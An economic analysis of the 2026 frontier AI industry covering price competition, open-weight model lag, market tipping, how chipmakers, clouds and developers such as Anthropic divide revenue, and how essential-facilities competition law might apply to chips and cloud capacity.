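A cut in token prices reduces a developer's margin only if its costs fall by less than the price. Cheaper tokens still worry some investors, and *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) reports them as a challenge to the case for the boom.

Falling prices are weak evidence of competition. Suppose a developer sells 100 batches of answers at $10 each, and each batch costs $6 to produce. Better chips and software then cut the cost to $1.50, the price falls to $5, and customers buy 300 batches. The gross margin rises from 40% to 70%, and gross profit from $400 to $1,050. Customers save $500 on the 100 batches they were already buying. If demand grows in a straight line as the price falls, the other 200 batches are worth $500 more to them than they pay. Even a monopolist facing this demand would now charge only $7,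 because the extra sales would more than make up for the lower price.

In early 2026, Anthropic's margin on serving customers rose by about as much as in this example, mostly because its costs fell. Its heavy users also paid much less than the list price. Nishball and colleagues estimated that Opus 4.7 cost them $0.99 per million tokens when it worked as an agent, compared with list prices of $5 for input and $25 for output. The cost was lower because an agent rereads the same material at every step, and Anthropic charges only $0.50 per million tokens for text the model has recently processed.

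### Entry and market shares

According to the OECD, eight developers offer the best performance available at some price, up from two three years earlier. The group includes large technology companies and newer specialists from the United States and China, and developers usually stay in it for only a few months. In total, 47 developers offered language models in April 2026, up from nine in January 2024.

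The count of eight overstates the choice that many customers have. It includes any developer whose model is the best at a very low price, even if that model can't do the work businesses pay Anthropic or OpenAI for. But several developers' best models are close in capability. In Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, OpenAI's best model scored 159 in May 2026, Google's and Anthropic's scored 156 to 157, and Meta's scored 155. The top score has been rising by about 14 points a year, so Meta was less than four months behind, and the margins of error overlapped.

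Nobody publishes reliable market shares. Google's revenue from models is combined with that of much larger businesses, and OpenAI's latest audited accounts cover 2025. The best substitute is data from OpenRouter, a marketplace that sells access to models from almost every developer. Zhang and colleagues reconstructed its weekly sales of 358 model versions. In a typical week, the ten highest-earning versions took 88% of the revenue. But after a launch period of about a month, a frontier version lost half of its revenue share in 12 weeks and 96% in a year. Newer models from rival companies took about four-fifths of the lost share, or about two-thirds under a different definition of a frontier version.

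The market grew about twelvefold over a typical version's first year, so versions that lost share did not always lose revenue. The median frontier version still on sale after a year earned only 8% less on OpenRouter than it had at the start. OpenRouter's customers can also switch models unusually easily, since most are application developers who only need to edit a line of code. Large companies with negotiated contracts buy elsewhere, and companies that have tested a model thoroughly for their own systems probably replace it more slowly.

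Zhang and colleagues distinguish a model version from the capability its developer carries into the next one. They estimate that this capability loses only 40% to 50% of its value in a year. A good developer's position can therefore last much longer than any of its models, even when customers leave quickly.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones on the Epoch AI index by an average of eight points, or four months, measured as the time since a closed model first reached the same level. Eight points would take almost seven months at the usual pace of 14 points a year, but closed models had recently improved faster than that. *How far behind is open-source AI* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives an example from another index. In June 2026 the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching GPT-5.4, which was only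 3.4 months older, but Claude Fable 5 had already reached 60.

Open-weight models lag further behind the frontier in some skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at six to seven months for cybersecurity in October 2026 and about seven months for judging photographs of furniture assembly. Britain's AI institute estimated four to seven months for cybersecurity, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

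Public benchmarks may also make the lag look too short, because developers can train on the questions. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on tests with secret questions. Zhu found signs consistent with such training in six of the nine older benchmarks he could check, though not only among open-weight models. For practical work, then, a lag of six to ten months seems more likely than four. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the gap widened slightly between October 2025 and May 2026.

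At the rate of decline on OpenRouter, a frontier model loses about seven-eighths of its revenue share in eight months. By the time an open-weight model can match it, most of its customers there have switched to better models. Open-weight models therefore mainly compete with closed developers' older and cheaper products. Tabarrok adds that closed developers also keep making a given level of ability cheaper, as with GPT-5.6 Luna, so they can defend even that part of the market. But their margins there may be thin because many companies can host an equivalent open-weight model.

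### Will profits be competed away?

Garicano and Saa-Requejo expect competition to leave developers with little profit. A business that uses a language model sends text and gets text back, so it can change provider by changing a setting. Nothing ties it to a model the way friends tie users to Facebook. If the leading developers raised prices together, customers could switch to open-weight models. The popular Chinese model MiniMax M2.5 cost $1.15 per million output tokens when Claude Opus 4.6 cost $25. Developers also have to reinvest whatever they earn, because competitors catch up with any developer that slows down.

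Nishball and colleagues expect developers' profits to last. In their experience, open-weight models do noticeably worse than closed ones at real knowledge work, despite their benchmark scores. They conclude that a model such as Kimi K2.6 hardly affects what Anthropic can charge for Opus, which costs six times as much. They also argue that no developer has enough compute to serve the whole market, so none has much to gain by undercutting the others.

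The two sides partly disagree about what makes customers switch. On OpenRouter, where switching is about as easy as it can be, customers leave quickly, but Zhang and colleagues found that price competition explains almost none of the loss. Customers move to more capable models. Easy switching therefore threatens a developer that falls behind, but it doesn't force the leader to sell at cost.

They also disagree about how much a small advantage in quality is worth. Suppose a programming task costs $0.40 with an open-weight model, which fails 20% of the time, and $2.50 with a closed one, which fails 10% of the time. If each failure wastes $30 of a programmer's time, the closed model saves an average of $3 per task for an extra $2.10, so it is the better choice. If a failure wastes only $10, the saving is $1 and the open-weight model is better. Open-weight models therefore limit the price of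 closed ones more tightly where mistakes are cheap to fix.

OpenRouter's sales fit this pattern. In programming, which makes up half of the classified use, a frontier version's share halves in nine weeks. In role-play it takes seven months, and in translation the share doesn't decline at all, presumably because older models are good enough. Garicano and Saa-Requejo think that most of the economy resembles translation more than programming. A tax authority can already use AI to flag suspicious returns, for example, but it still has to justify every decision legally, and a better model wouldn't help much with that. They cite the Stanford AI Index, which found that agents handled less than 10% of activity in almost every business function. If they are right, leading developers earn good margins today partly because quality happens to matter a lot in their first large market.

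Scarce compute can keep prices above cost even when developers compete, but only while the scarcity lasts. Suppose two equally good developers can each serve 40 customers at a cost of $2 per customer, and that 100 customers would buy at $2 but only 80 at $4. The price settles at $4, and neither developer gains by cutting it because neither has room for more customers. If each expands to serve 60, they can serve 120 customers between them, more than would buy even at $2, so competition pushes the price down to cost. The extra $2 was a scarcity rent on compute. A developer that leases its compute keeps this rent only until the contract expires and the cloud provider raises its price.

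Epoch AI found in mid-2026 that demand for tokens was growing much faster than supply, so the shortage still protects developers. But Nishball and colleagues' claim in May that agents had permanently raised the market price of a token looks doubtful. *AI prices hit new record lows*, an item in The AI Report newsletter, puts the average price at about $1.17 per million tokens in early August, 43% less than in late May. The source is weak, and part of the fall may come from customers moving to cheaper models, but prices clearly can go back down.

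The accounts published since May support each side on a different point. Garicano and Saa-Requejo cited a press report that Anthropic expected an operating profit of about $559 million in the second quarter and a return to losses later in the year. It made $1.0 billion and then lost $0.6 billion. Its margin on serving customers stayed high, as Nishball and colleagues had predicted, but spending on compute and on developing the next models used up the money. So far developers have competed mainly by spending on better models and less by cutting prices.

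This kind of competition is expensive. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that training costs rise 3.5-fold a year, so the revenue from each model has to pay for a much more expensive successor. If a developer's rivals dropped out, it could cut this spending and still keep most of its customers, and much of its gross margin would become rent. The size of future rents therefore depends mostly on whether developers keep competing.

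### The case for tipping

Korinek and Vipra describe today's competition as fierce but warn that it may end in tipping, the shift of a market from several rivals to one or a few lasting winners. Their argument begins with economies of scale. If developing models costs F a year, serving each unit costs c and the developer sells Q units, then

average cost = F / Q + c.

If a model costs $10 billion to develop and $2 per unit to supply, a developer that sells 10 billion units has an average cost of $3 per unit, while one that sells 2 billion has an average cost of $7. The smaller developer can't match the larger one's prices without losing money, unless it spends less on development and accepts a worse model.

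The same reasoning implies a limit on the number of developers. If customers pay the whole industry $60 billion a year more than it costs to serve them, at most six developers can each spend $10 billion on new models. If this surplus tripled every year while each developer's cost of staying at the frontier rose 3.5-fold, after two years the surplus would be $540 billion and the cost about $122 billion, enough for only four developers.

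Recent growth has been more favourable than that. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose twelvefold in a year, while its spending on compute has been growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. For the moment, the market can support several developers at the frontier. But the economist John Sutton argued in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) that a larger market does not necessarily support more firms when they compete through research or advertising. Each firm may spend more instead, which makes it even harder for others to join the leading group. A slowdown in revenue would endanger developers sooner, because they have already committed to buying compute for years ahead.

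Korinek and Vipra also point to economies of scope, which arise when one company can serve several markets more cheaply than separate specialists. A general model can write code, summarise contracts and answer medical questions, so its developer spreads the cost of training over all these uses. A company that built a model only for lawyers would have to recover the whole cost from lawyers. A general developer that pulled ahead of its rivals could therefore gain market share in many markets at once. Specialists can avoid most of this disadvantage by adapting an open-weight model, but only as long as someone else keeps paying to develop good ones.

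Economies of scale and scope do not guarantee a single winner. Building advanced passenger jets costs billions, and two companies have shared most of that market for decades. In AI, these economies are more likely to leave three or four frontier developers than one, particularly while Google and Meta can pay for their models out of other businesses. The argument that the market could tip more decisively toward one developer depends on a feedback loop, in which a better model speeds up the research that produces the next one.

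### Can AI research make a lead permanent?

Suppose two developers have equal staff and compute, but one is four months behind. If better models speed up research, the leader accelerates first and the follower does the same four months later, so the lag stays at four months but the difference in ability grows. At 14 index points a year, four months of progress is about 5 points; at 28 points a year, it is about 9. Customers will pay more for a larger difference, and the leader can spend the extra revenue on compute that its rival can't afford. The lag itself begins to lengthen only once the leader has this compute advantage.

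A leading developer could stay ahead by reserving its best models for its own researchers, and the OECD lists selective access to the most capable models among the risks to competition. Distillation, departing staff and published research help rivals catch up.

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and the company was about to sell shares to the public.

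A share of 26% implies a smaller acceleration than it may seem. If AI takes over a fraction a of the work and does it k times as fast, and the rest takes as long as before, then

speed-up = 1 / (1 − a + a / k).

With Claude's share of the research (a) at 0.26, research goes about 1.3 times as fast if Claude is ten times faster than people, and at most 1.35 times as fast if Claude needs no time. The true figure could be higher, since Claude also helps with work that people lead. It could be lower if Claude's share includes tasks nobody would otherwise have done, or if researchers are mostly waiting for compute to run their experiments. The trend is more striking than the level, since the limit would rise to 5 times if the share reached 80%.

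Google DeepMind reported in October that it had seen no significant acceleration in its AI progress. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. DeepMind's internal index of model ability had also risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment. Then, in an interview that The News International covered in November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of DeepMind's leaders, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in the company's recent gains.

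The October report deserves more weight because it rests on measurements, while Kavukcuoglu gave none to support his remark. The two may also be compatible. AI can contribute a great deal to each new model while overall progress stays steady, if the remaining problems are getting harder. Epoch AI's index shows no clear acceleration either, since the best score has risen along a roughly straight line since September 2024. But the units of such an index are arbitrary, so a straight line doesn't prove that useful ability is growing at a constant rate. In October, Epoch AI answered "not yet" when asked whether AI could automate AI research.

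A modest acceleration could still matter if only one developer had it. If a developer with a three-month lead worked 35% faster than its rivals, it would be more than 11 months ahead after two years, further than open-weight models now trail. But OpenAI and Google also use their own models for research. If AI made them 25% faster and the leader 35% faster, the lead would grow to only about five months over the same two years. AI-assisted research would tip the market toward one developer only if that developer kept a large speed advantage for years while its rivals used tools almost as good.

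## How suppliers, clouds and developers divide the money

A developer's competitors limit what it can charge. The share of revenue it keeps also depends on what suppliers charge for chips and computing time, and some of those suppliers have hardly any competitors.

### When several owners each control something essential

The French economist Augustin Cournot studied this problem in 1838, using the example of brass, which is made from copper and zinc. Suppose one firm owns all the copper and another all the zinc, neither has any costs, and buyers take a − P units of brass at a total price of P. If copper costs p₁ and zinc p₂, the copper owner earns

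p₁ × (a − p₁ − p₂),

which is highest when p₁ = (a − p₂) / 2. The same holds for the zinc owner, so each ends up charging a/3 and buyers pay 2a/3. One owner of both metals would charge only a/2. The separate owners charge more because each ignores the sales that a higher price costs the other.

| Owners, with a = 12 | Total price | Units sold | Combined profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One merged owner | $6 | 6 | $36 |
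| Two owners who set prices at the same time | $8 | 4 | $32 |
| Two owners, one of whom sets its price first | $9 | 3 | $27 |

A merger of two such owners helps buyers, unlike a merger of two competitors. The last row is closer to the AI supply chain, where each company sells to the next. There, the first owner charges $6 and the second adds $3. The first earns $18 and the second earns $9.

A contract can also remove the double markup. If a cloud provider charges a fixed sum for a block of capacity and nothing extra for using it, the developer has no reason to hold back sales to save on compute. Anthropic's largest contracts work partly like this, because Anthropic owes a minimum amount whether or not it uses the compute, and more use adds nothing to the bill until it reaches that minimum.

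Cournot's result assumes that the owners could supply more, which they can't do during a shortage. If they can supply only two units, the price is $10 whether there is one owner or two, and a merger would not lower it. The owners still have to divide the $20 in revenue. If one input is short and several firms compete to supply the other, the owner of the short input gets nearly all of it, as Teece's bottleneck rule implies.

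If each input has a single owner, either owner can block the sale, and the split depends on what each could earn alone. Suppose a cloud provider could earn $12 of the $20 using chips it designed itself. Nvidia's chips then add only $8, and if the two companies share that gain equally, Nvidia gets $4. A cloud provider can therefore profit from designing its own chips even if it keeps buying Nvidia's.

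### Hold-up

A company's bargaining position weakens once it has spent money it can't get back. Suppose a cloud provider builds a $10 billion data centre around one developer's needs. Running it will cost another $1 billion, and the developer has agreed to pay $14 billion. Other customers would pay only $7 billion because they would have to adapt their software. Once the data centre is finished, the developer can insist on paying just over $7 billion. The provider is better off accepting than refusing, but it still loses almost $4 billion on the project.

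This is hold-up, which means demanding better terms from a partner that has already invested. Benjamin Klein, Robert Crawford and Armen Alchian described it in 1978 as the capture of a quasi-rent, and argued that firms sign long contracts or merge to prevent it. A provider that foresees hold-up and has no protection won't build. Developers face the same danger, because one that has tuned its models to Amazon's Trainium chips can't leave quickly if Amazon raises its prices.

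Long contracts fix the price before the capacity is built. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic must spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, or pay the difference. It can leave the Amazon contract only if Amazon fails to fix a serious breach. Under the Microsoft contract, Anthropic can cancel any block of capacity that Microsoft has not delivered.

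Integration avoids the negotiation, but it takes a lot of capital and leaves the buyer with a single supplier. Anthropic has barely begun to move in this direction, and spent only $482 million on capital equipment in the first half of 2026. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that the company plans to set up its own data centres, and Tully reports that it will buy some of its own chips.

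### Where $100 of revenue goes

In the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic spent $58 on compute and infrastructure for every $100 of revenue. Following that $58 upstream takes several assumptions:

- One cloud provider supplies all the compute, using new Nvidia systems at long-term rates.
- Electricity, staff and maintenance cost the provider $8.
- The provider earns 15.6% a year over five years, which Nishball and colleagues treat as roughly the minimum for going ahead.
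- Chips and other equipment make up 80% of what a data centre costs to build, the share that Tully gives, and all of that money goes to Nvidia.
- Nvidia's production costs are $2.60 for memory, $2 for TSMC and $2 for everything else. This split is a guess.

At a return of 15.6% a year, investors have to get back about $1.51 over the five years for each dollar they invest. The $50 left after running costs therefore covers an investment of $33 and a return of $17. Nvidia gets $26 of the $33. At its latest margins, it spends about $7 of that on production and $2 on research and overheads, and keeps almost $18.

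| Stage | Receives | Probable rent | How the rent is estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | $100 | about $10 | Earlier estimate for Anthropic, with a range of $5 to $30 |
| Cloud provider | $58 | none | Earns only the return its investors require |
| Nvidia | $26 | about $16 | Operating profit, less $2 as a return for investors |
| Memory makers | $2.60 | up to $2 | Micron accepted about a quarter of today's price a year earlier |
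| TSMC | $2 | $0.30 to $1.20 | From the margin added since 2010 to the whole operating profit |

Nvidia's rent is larger than all the others combined. The memory makers have higher margins than Nvidia but only a tenth of its revenue. ASML would receive only cents of the $100.

The cloud provider's rent is zero only because of the assumptions. A provider that bought its chips before the shortage, or sells compute on short contracts, earns more. Cloud providers also take fees on the sales they handle for Anthropic, and those sales make up nearly half of its revenue. A 20% fee on half of the $100 would bring the provider another $10, although some of that pays for real sales work. The memory figure is probably too high for chips installed before memory prices soared.

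The assumption about Nvidia matters most, because Anthropic also uses other chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that Anthropic had compute equal to at least a million H100s at the end of 2025. About half a million of those were Trainium chips at a single Amazon campus, and Anthropic also rented Google's TPUs.

Suppose instead that the whole $58 paid for computing on custom chips that cost as much to produce as Nvidia's and did the same work, and that the cloud provider's design partner took a 50% gross margin. The equipment would cost $13 instead of $26, and the provider could cover its costs and its investors' return with $38. If it still charged $58, it would keep the other $20 as rent. If it charged $38, the developer would keep that $20. Custom chips often do less work than Nvidia's, so the real saving is probably smaller. Either way, the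 largest upstream rent depends on who designs the chip.

### Anthropic's commitments

Anthropic had committed $900.9 billion to compute and other infrastructure by 10 November, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). About $71 billion of this is due in the year to September 2027, slightly more than Anthropic's annualised third-quarter revenue. Another $381 billion is due by the end of 2030, and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045.

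Most of Anthropic's AI commitments are hard to escape. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) breaks down the slightly lower total in the previous filing. Of this, $213.8 billion either depended on unmet conditions, such as the supplier securing finance or permits, or came with a right to terminate. The remaining $682 billion, or 76%, was firm. Tully's figure of 70% comes from an earlier filing and covers only seven contracts, worth $630 billion. Even the firm contracts generally oblige Anthropic to pay only for capacity that the supplier delivers. But the total leaves out $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic expects to pay under agreements with no fixed value.

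Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX are large but easy to leave. SpaceX owns xAI, a competing developer, and rents Anthropic data centres that xAI had built for itself. In May the price was $1.25 billion a month. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that the amended terms come to about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered everything, which is more than half of Anthropic's monthly revenue in the third quarter. Either side can give 90 days' notice to end one agreement from January 2027 and the other from March. Anthropic could therefore lose this compute to a competitor by the end of May 2027, but it could also stop paying for it if demand fell.

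### Shares and acquisitions

Several suppliers also own part of Anthropic. Cape Fear Advisors puts Amazon's stake after the November share offering at 14.6% and Google's at 13.4%. Amazon also holds notes that would raise its stake to 23.6% if it converted them all, but an ownership cap delays that. Suppliers also back OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor. Amazon put $50 billion and Nvidia put $30 billion into OpenAI's $122 billion funding round in March 2026, according to the investment firm inter.capital.

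Seven suppliers agreed to buy another $26 billion of Anthropic's shares at the offering price of $83. Google and Nvidia committed $10 billion each, AMD $2.5 billion, Broadcom, Micron and Microsoft $1 billion each, and an arm of TSMC $0.5 billion. These shares carry no votes (Yicai's *谷歌、英伟达等七家公司承诺向Anthropic投资260亿美元* (2026)). The purchase depended on the public offering, which was due to close on 20 November, a day after trading began (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Open 34% Above IPO Price as Prospectus Details Infrastructure Commitments* (2026)).

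Some of this money was tied to a supply deal. Under a hardware contract in July, AMD promised to buy up to $5 billion of shares, and its purchase counts towards that amount. Micron, Samsung and SK Hynix had already invested in May, when Anthropic (2026) said the relationships would help it expand its compute.

Nvidia is also expanding further down the chain. In September it agreed to pay $12.93 billion for Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Huang (2026) says the site has more than 18 million users and 3 million models, and promises that nobody will need Nvidia's chips to use it. The deal had not closed by 4 December. EconoTimes (2026) reports in *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* that it still needs regulators' approval.

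In Cournot's model, the owner of one essential input gains when the other gets cheaper, because buyers can then spend more on the first. Good free models make customers less dependent on the developers but still need chips to run, so Nvidia may profit from keeping Hugging Face open to everyone. But it could also make the site work slightly better with its own chips, which would be hard to prove. The US Justice Department is asking whether buying Hugging Face would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point (Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*). It has also been investigating Nvidia's wider business practices for years (Hess (2026), in *Nvidia under probe by US justice officials over Hugging Face acquisition*).

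### Google owns most of the chain

Google depends on outsiders mainly for manufacturing, which TSMC and the memory makers handle. It already has a huge audience for its models. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, more than any other company.

Under the assumptions of the $100 example, compute that costs an outside developer $58 would cost Google about $38. In a shortage, the $38 understates Google's cost of running its own models, because Google gives up rental income on every TPU it uses itself, and that loss doesn't appear in its accounts.

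Google also earns money from Anthropic, by selling it compute and taking a fee on some of its sales. It owns 13.4% of Anthropic's shares and competes with it for customers. About half of Google's machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which serves outside customers as well as companies that use Google's own models. Google has evidently concluded that it earns more by renting some of its chips to a competitor than by keeping them all.

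### Do these ties share risk or shut out rivals?

A supplier that owns shares in its customer has less reason to charge that customer high prices. In Cournot's example, suppose the copper owner also receives 15% of the zinc owner's profit. If both still set prices at the same time, the copper owner charges less and the total price falls from $8.00 to $7.79. A full merger would lower it to $6.00, so the shares achieve about a tenth of that reduction. Shares also let a young company pay for compute with its future profits. In this reading, the ownership ties are a sensible answer to hold-up and double markups.

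These partnerships could also harm competition. Staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) studied Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic, using internal documents that the agency ordered the companies to provide. Their report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (January 2025), found that the cloud providers had received shares and, in some cases, part of the developer's revenue and certain rights of consultation, control or exclusivity. The developers had to spend much of the investment on the investor's cloud services.

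The FTC's staff thought deals between cloud providers and AI developers could leave other developers short of compute and engineers, make it harder for the developers in the deals to switch cloud providers, and give the cloud providers confidential information about AI development. The staff presented these as possible effects and did not accuse anyone of breaking the law. Two of the five commissioners dissented from part of the report.

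Britain's Competition and Markets Authority had counted more than 90 partnerships and investments in AI by April 2024, all involving the same few technology companies. It later examined the three partnerships in the FTC's study and decided that none qualified for a full merger investigation. Those decisions depended on legal thresholds for control and size, so the authority did not rule on whether the partnerships harmed competition.

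Developers have become less dependent on a single cloud provider since then. OpenAI relied on Microsoft for years but signed with Google in 2025 and with Amazon in February 2026. Anthropic uses three kinds of chip and at least four large suppliers. Google would gain more than most from cutting Anthropic off, yet has agreed to supply it until 2033. This is good evidence that cloud providers aren't using the partnerships to withhold compute from leading developers.

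Smaller developers have more reason to worry. Anthropic and OpenAI together used only 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, but Epoch AI calculates that if their compute keeps growing a third faster than the world's, their share will double in two and a half years. Contracts that run into the 2030s could then limit newcomers to the compute that remains. Large orders also pay for new capacity, though, so some of the contracted compute would not have existed without them.

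The financial ties between suppliers, clouds and developers make it harder to see who earns what. Suppose Nvidia invests $10 billion in a developer that spends it all on Nvidia's systems. Nvidia reports $10 billion of sales and, at a 75% margin, $7.5 billion of gross profit. In effect, it has swapped hardware for shares. If the shares lose half their value, Nvidia has in effect sold the hardware at half price, but the margin it reported on the sale stays at 75%.

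How much this distorts the accounts depends on the developer. The suppliers' $26 billion equals less than five months of Anthropic's revenue, so customers are paying for most of what Anthropic buys. The $80 billion that Amazon and Nvidia put into OpenAI equals more than three years of its revenue at the February rate. Suppliers' money could therefore be funding much of OpenAI's spending, including some of the sales those suppliers report.

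Outsiders can see only part of how this money is divided. Cape Fear Advisors notes that suppliers never list the biggest compute deals separately in their accounts. Google's sales to Anthropic, for instance, are part of a backlog of hundreds of billions of dollars. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) used more than 13,000 public documents to trace links among about 9,700 organisations, but they warn that such documents leave out private deals. They also point out that money moving in a circle among AI companies can be a sign of a healthy industry or of an attempt to inflate valuations.

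The cross-investments have a weakness as a way of sharing risk, because the investor's income can fall at the same time as the developer's. If demand for AI drops, Nvidia will sell fewer chips and its Anthropic and OpenAI shares will lose value. Public investors, who paid $81 billion for Anthropic shares in November, spread the risk much more widely.

### Who loses if demand disappoints

Customers can leave with little or no notice. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that, as of June, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come. That is just over 1% of what it has since promised its suppliers.

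*The AI Supply Chain Tug of War*, an undated essay by Cahn for the venture capital firm Sequoia, argued that every company in the chain tries to pass the risk of weak demand to someone else, and that the big cloud companies were accepting most of it. Anthropic's minimum payments have since moved much of that risk to its own shareholders, including Amazon and Google. Dario Amodei said in December 2025 that the company bases its plans on a low growth forecast, with only about a 10% chance that actual growth will be lower.

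Suppose Anthropic's revenue stopped growing at $68 billion a year and its costs other than compute, share pay and donations stayed at 27% of revenue. It would have about $50 billion a year for compute, but it owes $71 billion in the first year and an average of $117 billion a year after that through 2030. It could cover the gap until roughly the end of 2030 with the $132 billion it held in September, plus about $79 billion from the public offering and $26 billion from its suppliers. If revenue fell instead, the money would run out sooner. By the time it ran out, shareholders would already have lost most of their investment, since the share price is based on expectations of rapid growth.

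If Anthropic couldn't pay, the cloud providers would be left with data centres that they could rent to others only at lower prices, because other developers would probably be cutting back too. Lenders would also suffer. Broadcom was in talks in August to raise more than $60 billion of debt for chips for Anthropic and others (Dina, 2026, *Broadcom seeks $60bn of debt for Anthropic's chips*). The European Central Bank estimates that large technology companies had more than $4 trillion of off-balance-sheet commitments in the second quarter, many of which could burden them much as debt would.

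Nvidia keeps the money from chips it has already sold, but it has also made large commitments to its suppliers. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) reports that these commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in the latest quarter. The new total equals about five quarters of operating profit at the current rate. In a slump, Nvidia would have to pay for components while its customers postponed their orders.

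## When the law forces an owner to share an essential facility

A developer that cannot buy chips, data or access to a model on acceptable terms may ask a court or regulator to order the owner to supply them. Competition law normally lets companies choose whom they deal with. The main exception is for essential facilities, which are assets that rivals need and cannot reasonably duplicate.

### The American doctrine

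In the early twentieth century, about two dozen railways met at St. Louis. Fourteen of them jointly owned the company that controlled the rail bridges over the Mississippi, the ferry and the terminals, so no other railway could cross there without its consent. In United States v. Terminal Railroad Association (1912), the Supreme Court let the owners keep the system but ordered them to offer other railways either joint ownership or use of the system on equal terms. The owners were competitors who had combined to control a bottleneck, and judges have been more hesitant to intervene when a single company refuses to share something it built.

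Lower courts later applied the idea to single companies. Project DISCO's *Antitrust in 60 Seconds* traces the name "essential facilities" to a 1977 appeals court decision and the clearest statement of the doctrine to MCI v. AT&T (1983). MCI sold long-distance calls but could reach most customers only through AT&T's local networks, and AT&T sold long-distance calls too. According to Stanford's *The AT&T Breakup*, the court required four elements:

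- A monopolist controls the essential facility.
- A competitor can't practically or reasonably duplicate it.
- The monopolist denies the competitor its use.
- Providing access is feasible.

The US Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States and Federal Trade Commission as Amici Curiae* describes the typical defendant as "a vertically integrated monopolist". AT&T, for example, gained long-distance customers by keeping MCI off its local networks. An owner that doesn't compete downstream has no rival there to exclude.

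The government filed that brief in Verizon v. Trinko (2004), which drastically narrowed the essential-facilities doctrine. A 1996 law already required local telephone companies to let competitors use their networks, and a customer of one competitor alleged that Verizon had deliberately filled that competitor's orders badly. The Supreme Court rejected the claim. It neither recognised nor repudiated the doctrine, but said it had no role where a regulator could already order access.

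The justices also narrowed the reach of Aspen Skiing (1985), which had been a strong precedent for plaintiffs. The owner of three of Aspen's four ski areas had ended a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth, then refused to sell that rival lift tickets even at full retail price. *Refusals to Deal*, a legal paper, observes that the court's view of the case changed radically with Trinko, which placed Aspen Skiing near the outer limit of liability. Lower courts have since usually asked whether the monopolist ended a voluntary, profitable arrangement and gave up short-term profit to hurt a rival. In 2021 a federal judge held that Facebook had no general duty to open its programming interfaces to competing apps.

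### The European tests

In *The Essential Facilities Doctrine*, Maurer and Scotchmer write that *Trinko* nearly abolished the doctrine in America while the European Commission reinvigorated it. The European test was strict at first. In the European Court of Justice's *Oscar Bronner* (1998), the publisher of an Austrian newspaper with 3.6% of national circulation wanted to join the country's only nationwide home-delivery scheme. The scheme belonged to Mediaprint, whose papers had 46.8%.

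The court set three conditions. The refusal had to be likely to eliminate all competition from the company asking for access, it had to lack an objective justification, and the service had to be indispensable, with no actual or potential substitute. Mediaprint's service wasn't indispensable, because Bronner could still sell papers by post and in shops. Bronner also had to show that a second delivery network would be unprofitable even for a publisher with a circulation comparable to Mediaprint's, not just for a small one. By that standard, a start-up can't win access to a frontier model just by showing that it lacks the billions needed to train one.

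When the facility is intellectual property, the refusal to share it must also block a new product. In Magill (1995), broadcasters had used copyright in their programme listings to block a weekly guide covering all channels, which viewers wanted and nobody offered. IMS Health (2004) concerned a map dividing Germany into 1,860 areas for reporting drug sales, which had become the industry's standard. The court held there that a refusal to license is abusive if the material is indispensable, the refusal blocks a new product with potential demand, it has no objective justification, and it eliminates all competition in the market the rival wants to enter. A rival that only wants to copy the owner's existing product therefore cannot compel a licence. In the Microsoft case in 2007, a lower EU court relaxed the new-product condition somewhat, accepting that a refusal could also be abusive if it held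 back technical development.

The Android Auto judgment of February 2025 made a bigger change. Google had refused to let the energy company Enel connect its app for finding charging stations to Android Auto, which puts phone apps on a car's screen. Italy's competition authority fined Google more than €102 million, although Enel's app was doing well without the connection. According to the Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-233/23* (2025), a dominant company that built its platform for others to use as well can be required to give access even if access isn't indispensable. It is enough that access makes the app more attractive to consumers and that the refusal could hinder competition. The company can still refuse if access would endanger the platform's security or integrity, or is technically impossible. Otherwise it must develop the connection within a reasonable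 time, and it may charge an appropriate fee.

Clifford Chance's *EU's Highest Court in Android Auto* (2025) points out that the older, stricter rules still apply to systems their owners never meant to share. A claimant therefore has a much stronger case if the owner has already opened the system to outsiders.

### Applying the tests to chips and cloud capacity

| Input | Can a rival duplicate it? | Whom does the owner refuse? | Is sharing workable? |
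|---|---|---|---|
| ASML's machines, TSMC's best processes | Not for years | Mostly Chinese customers, because of export controls | Yes, but capacity is short |
| Nvidia's chips and software | Yes, at great expense | Few rivals outright | Chips are short; software is easier to open |
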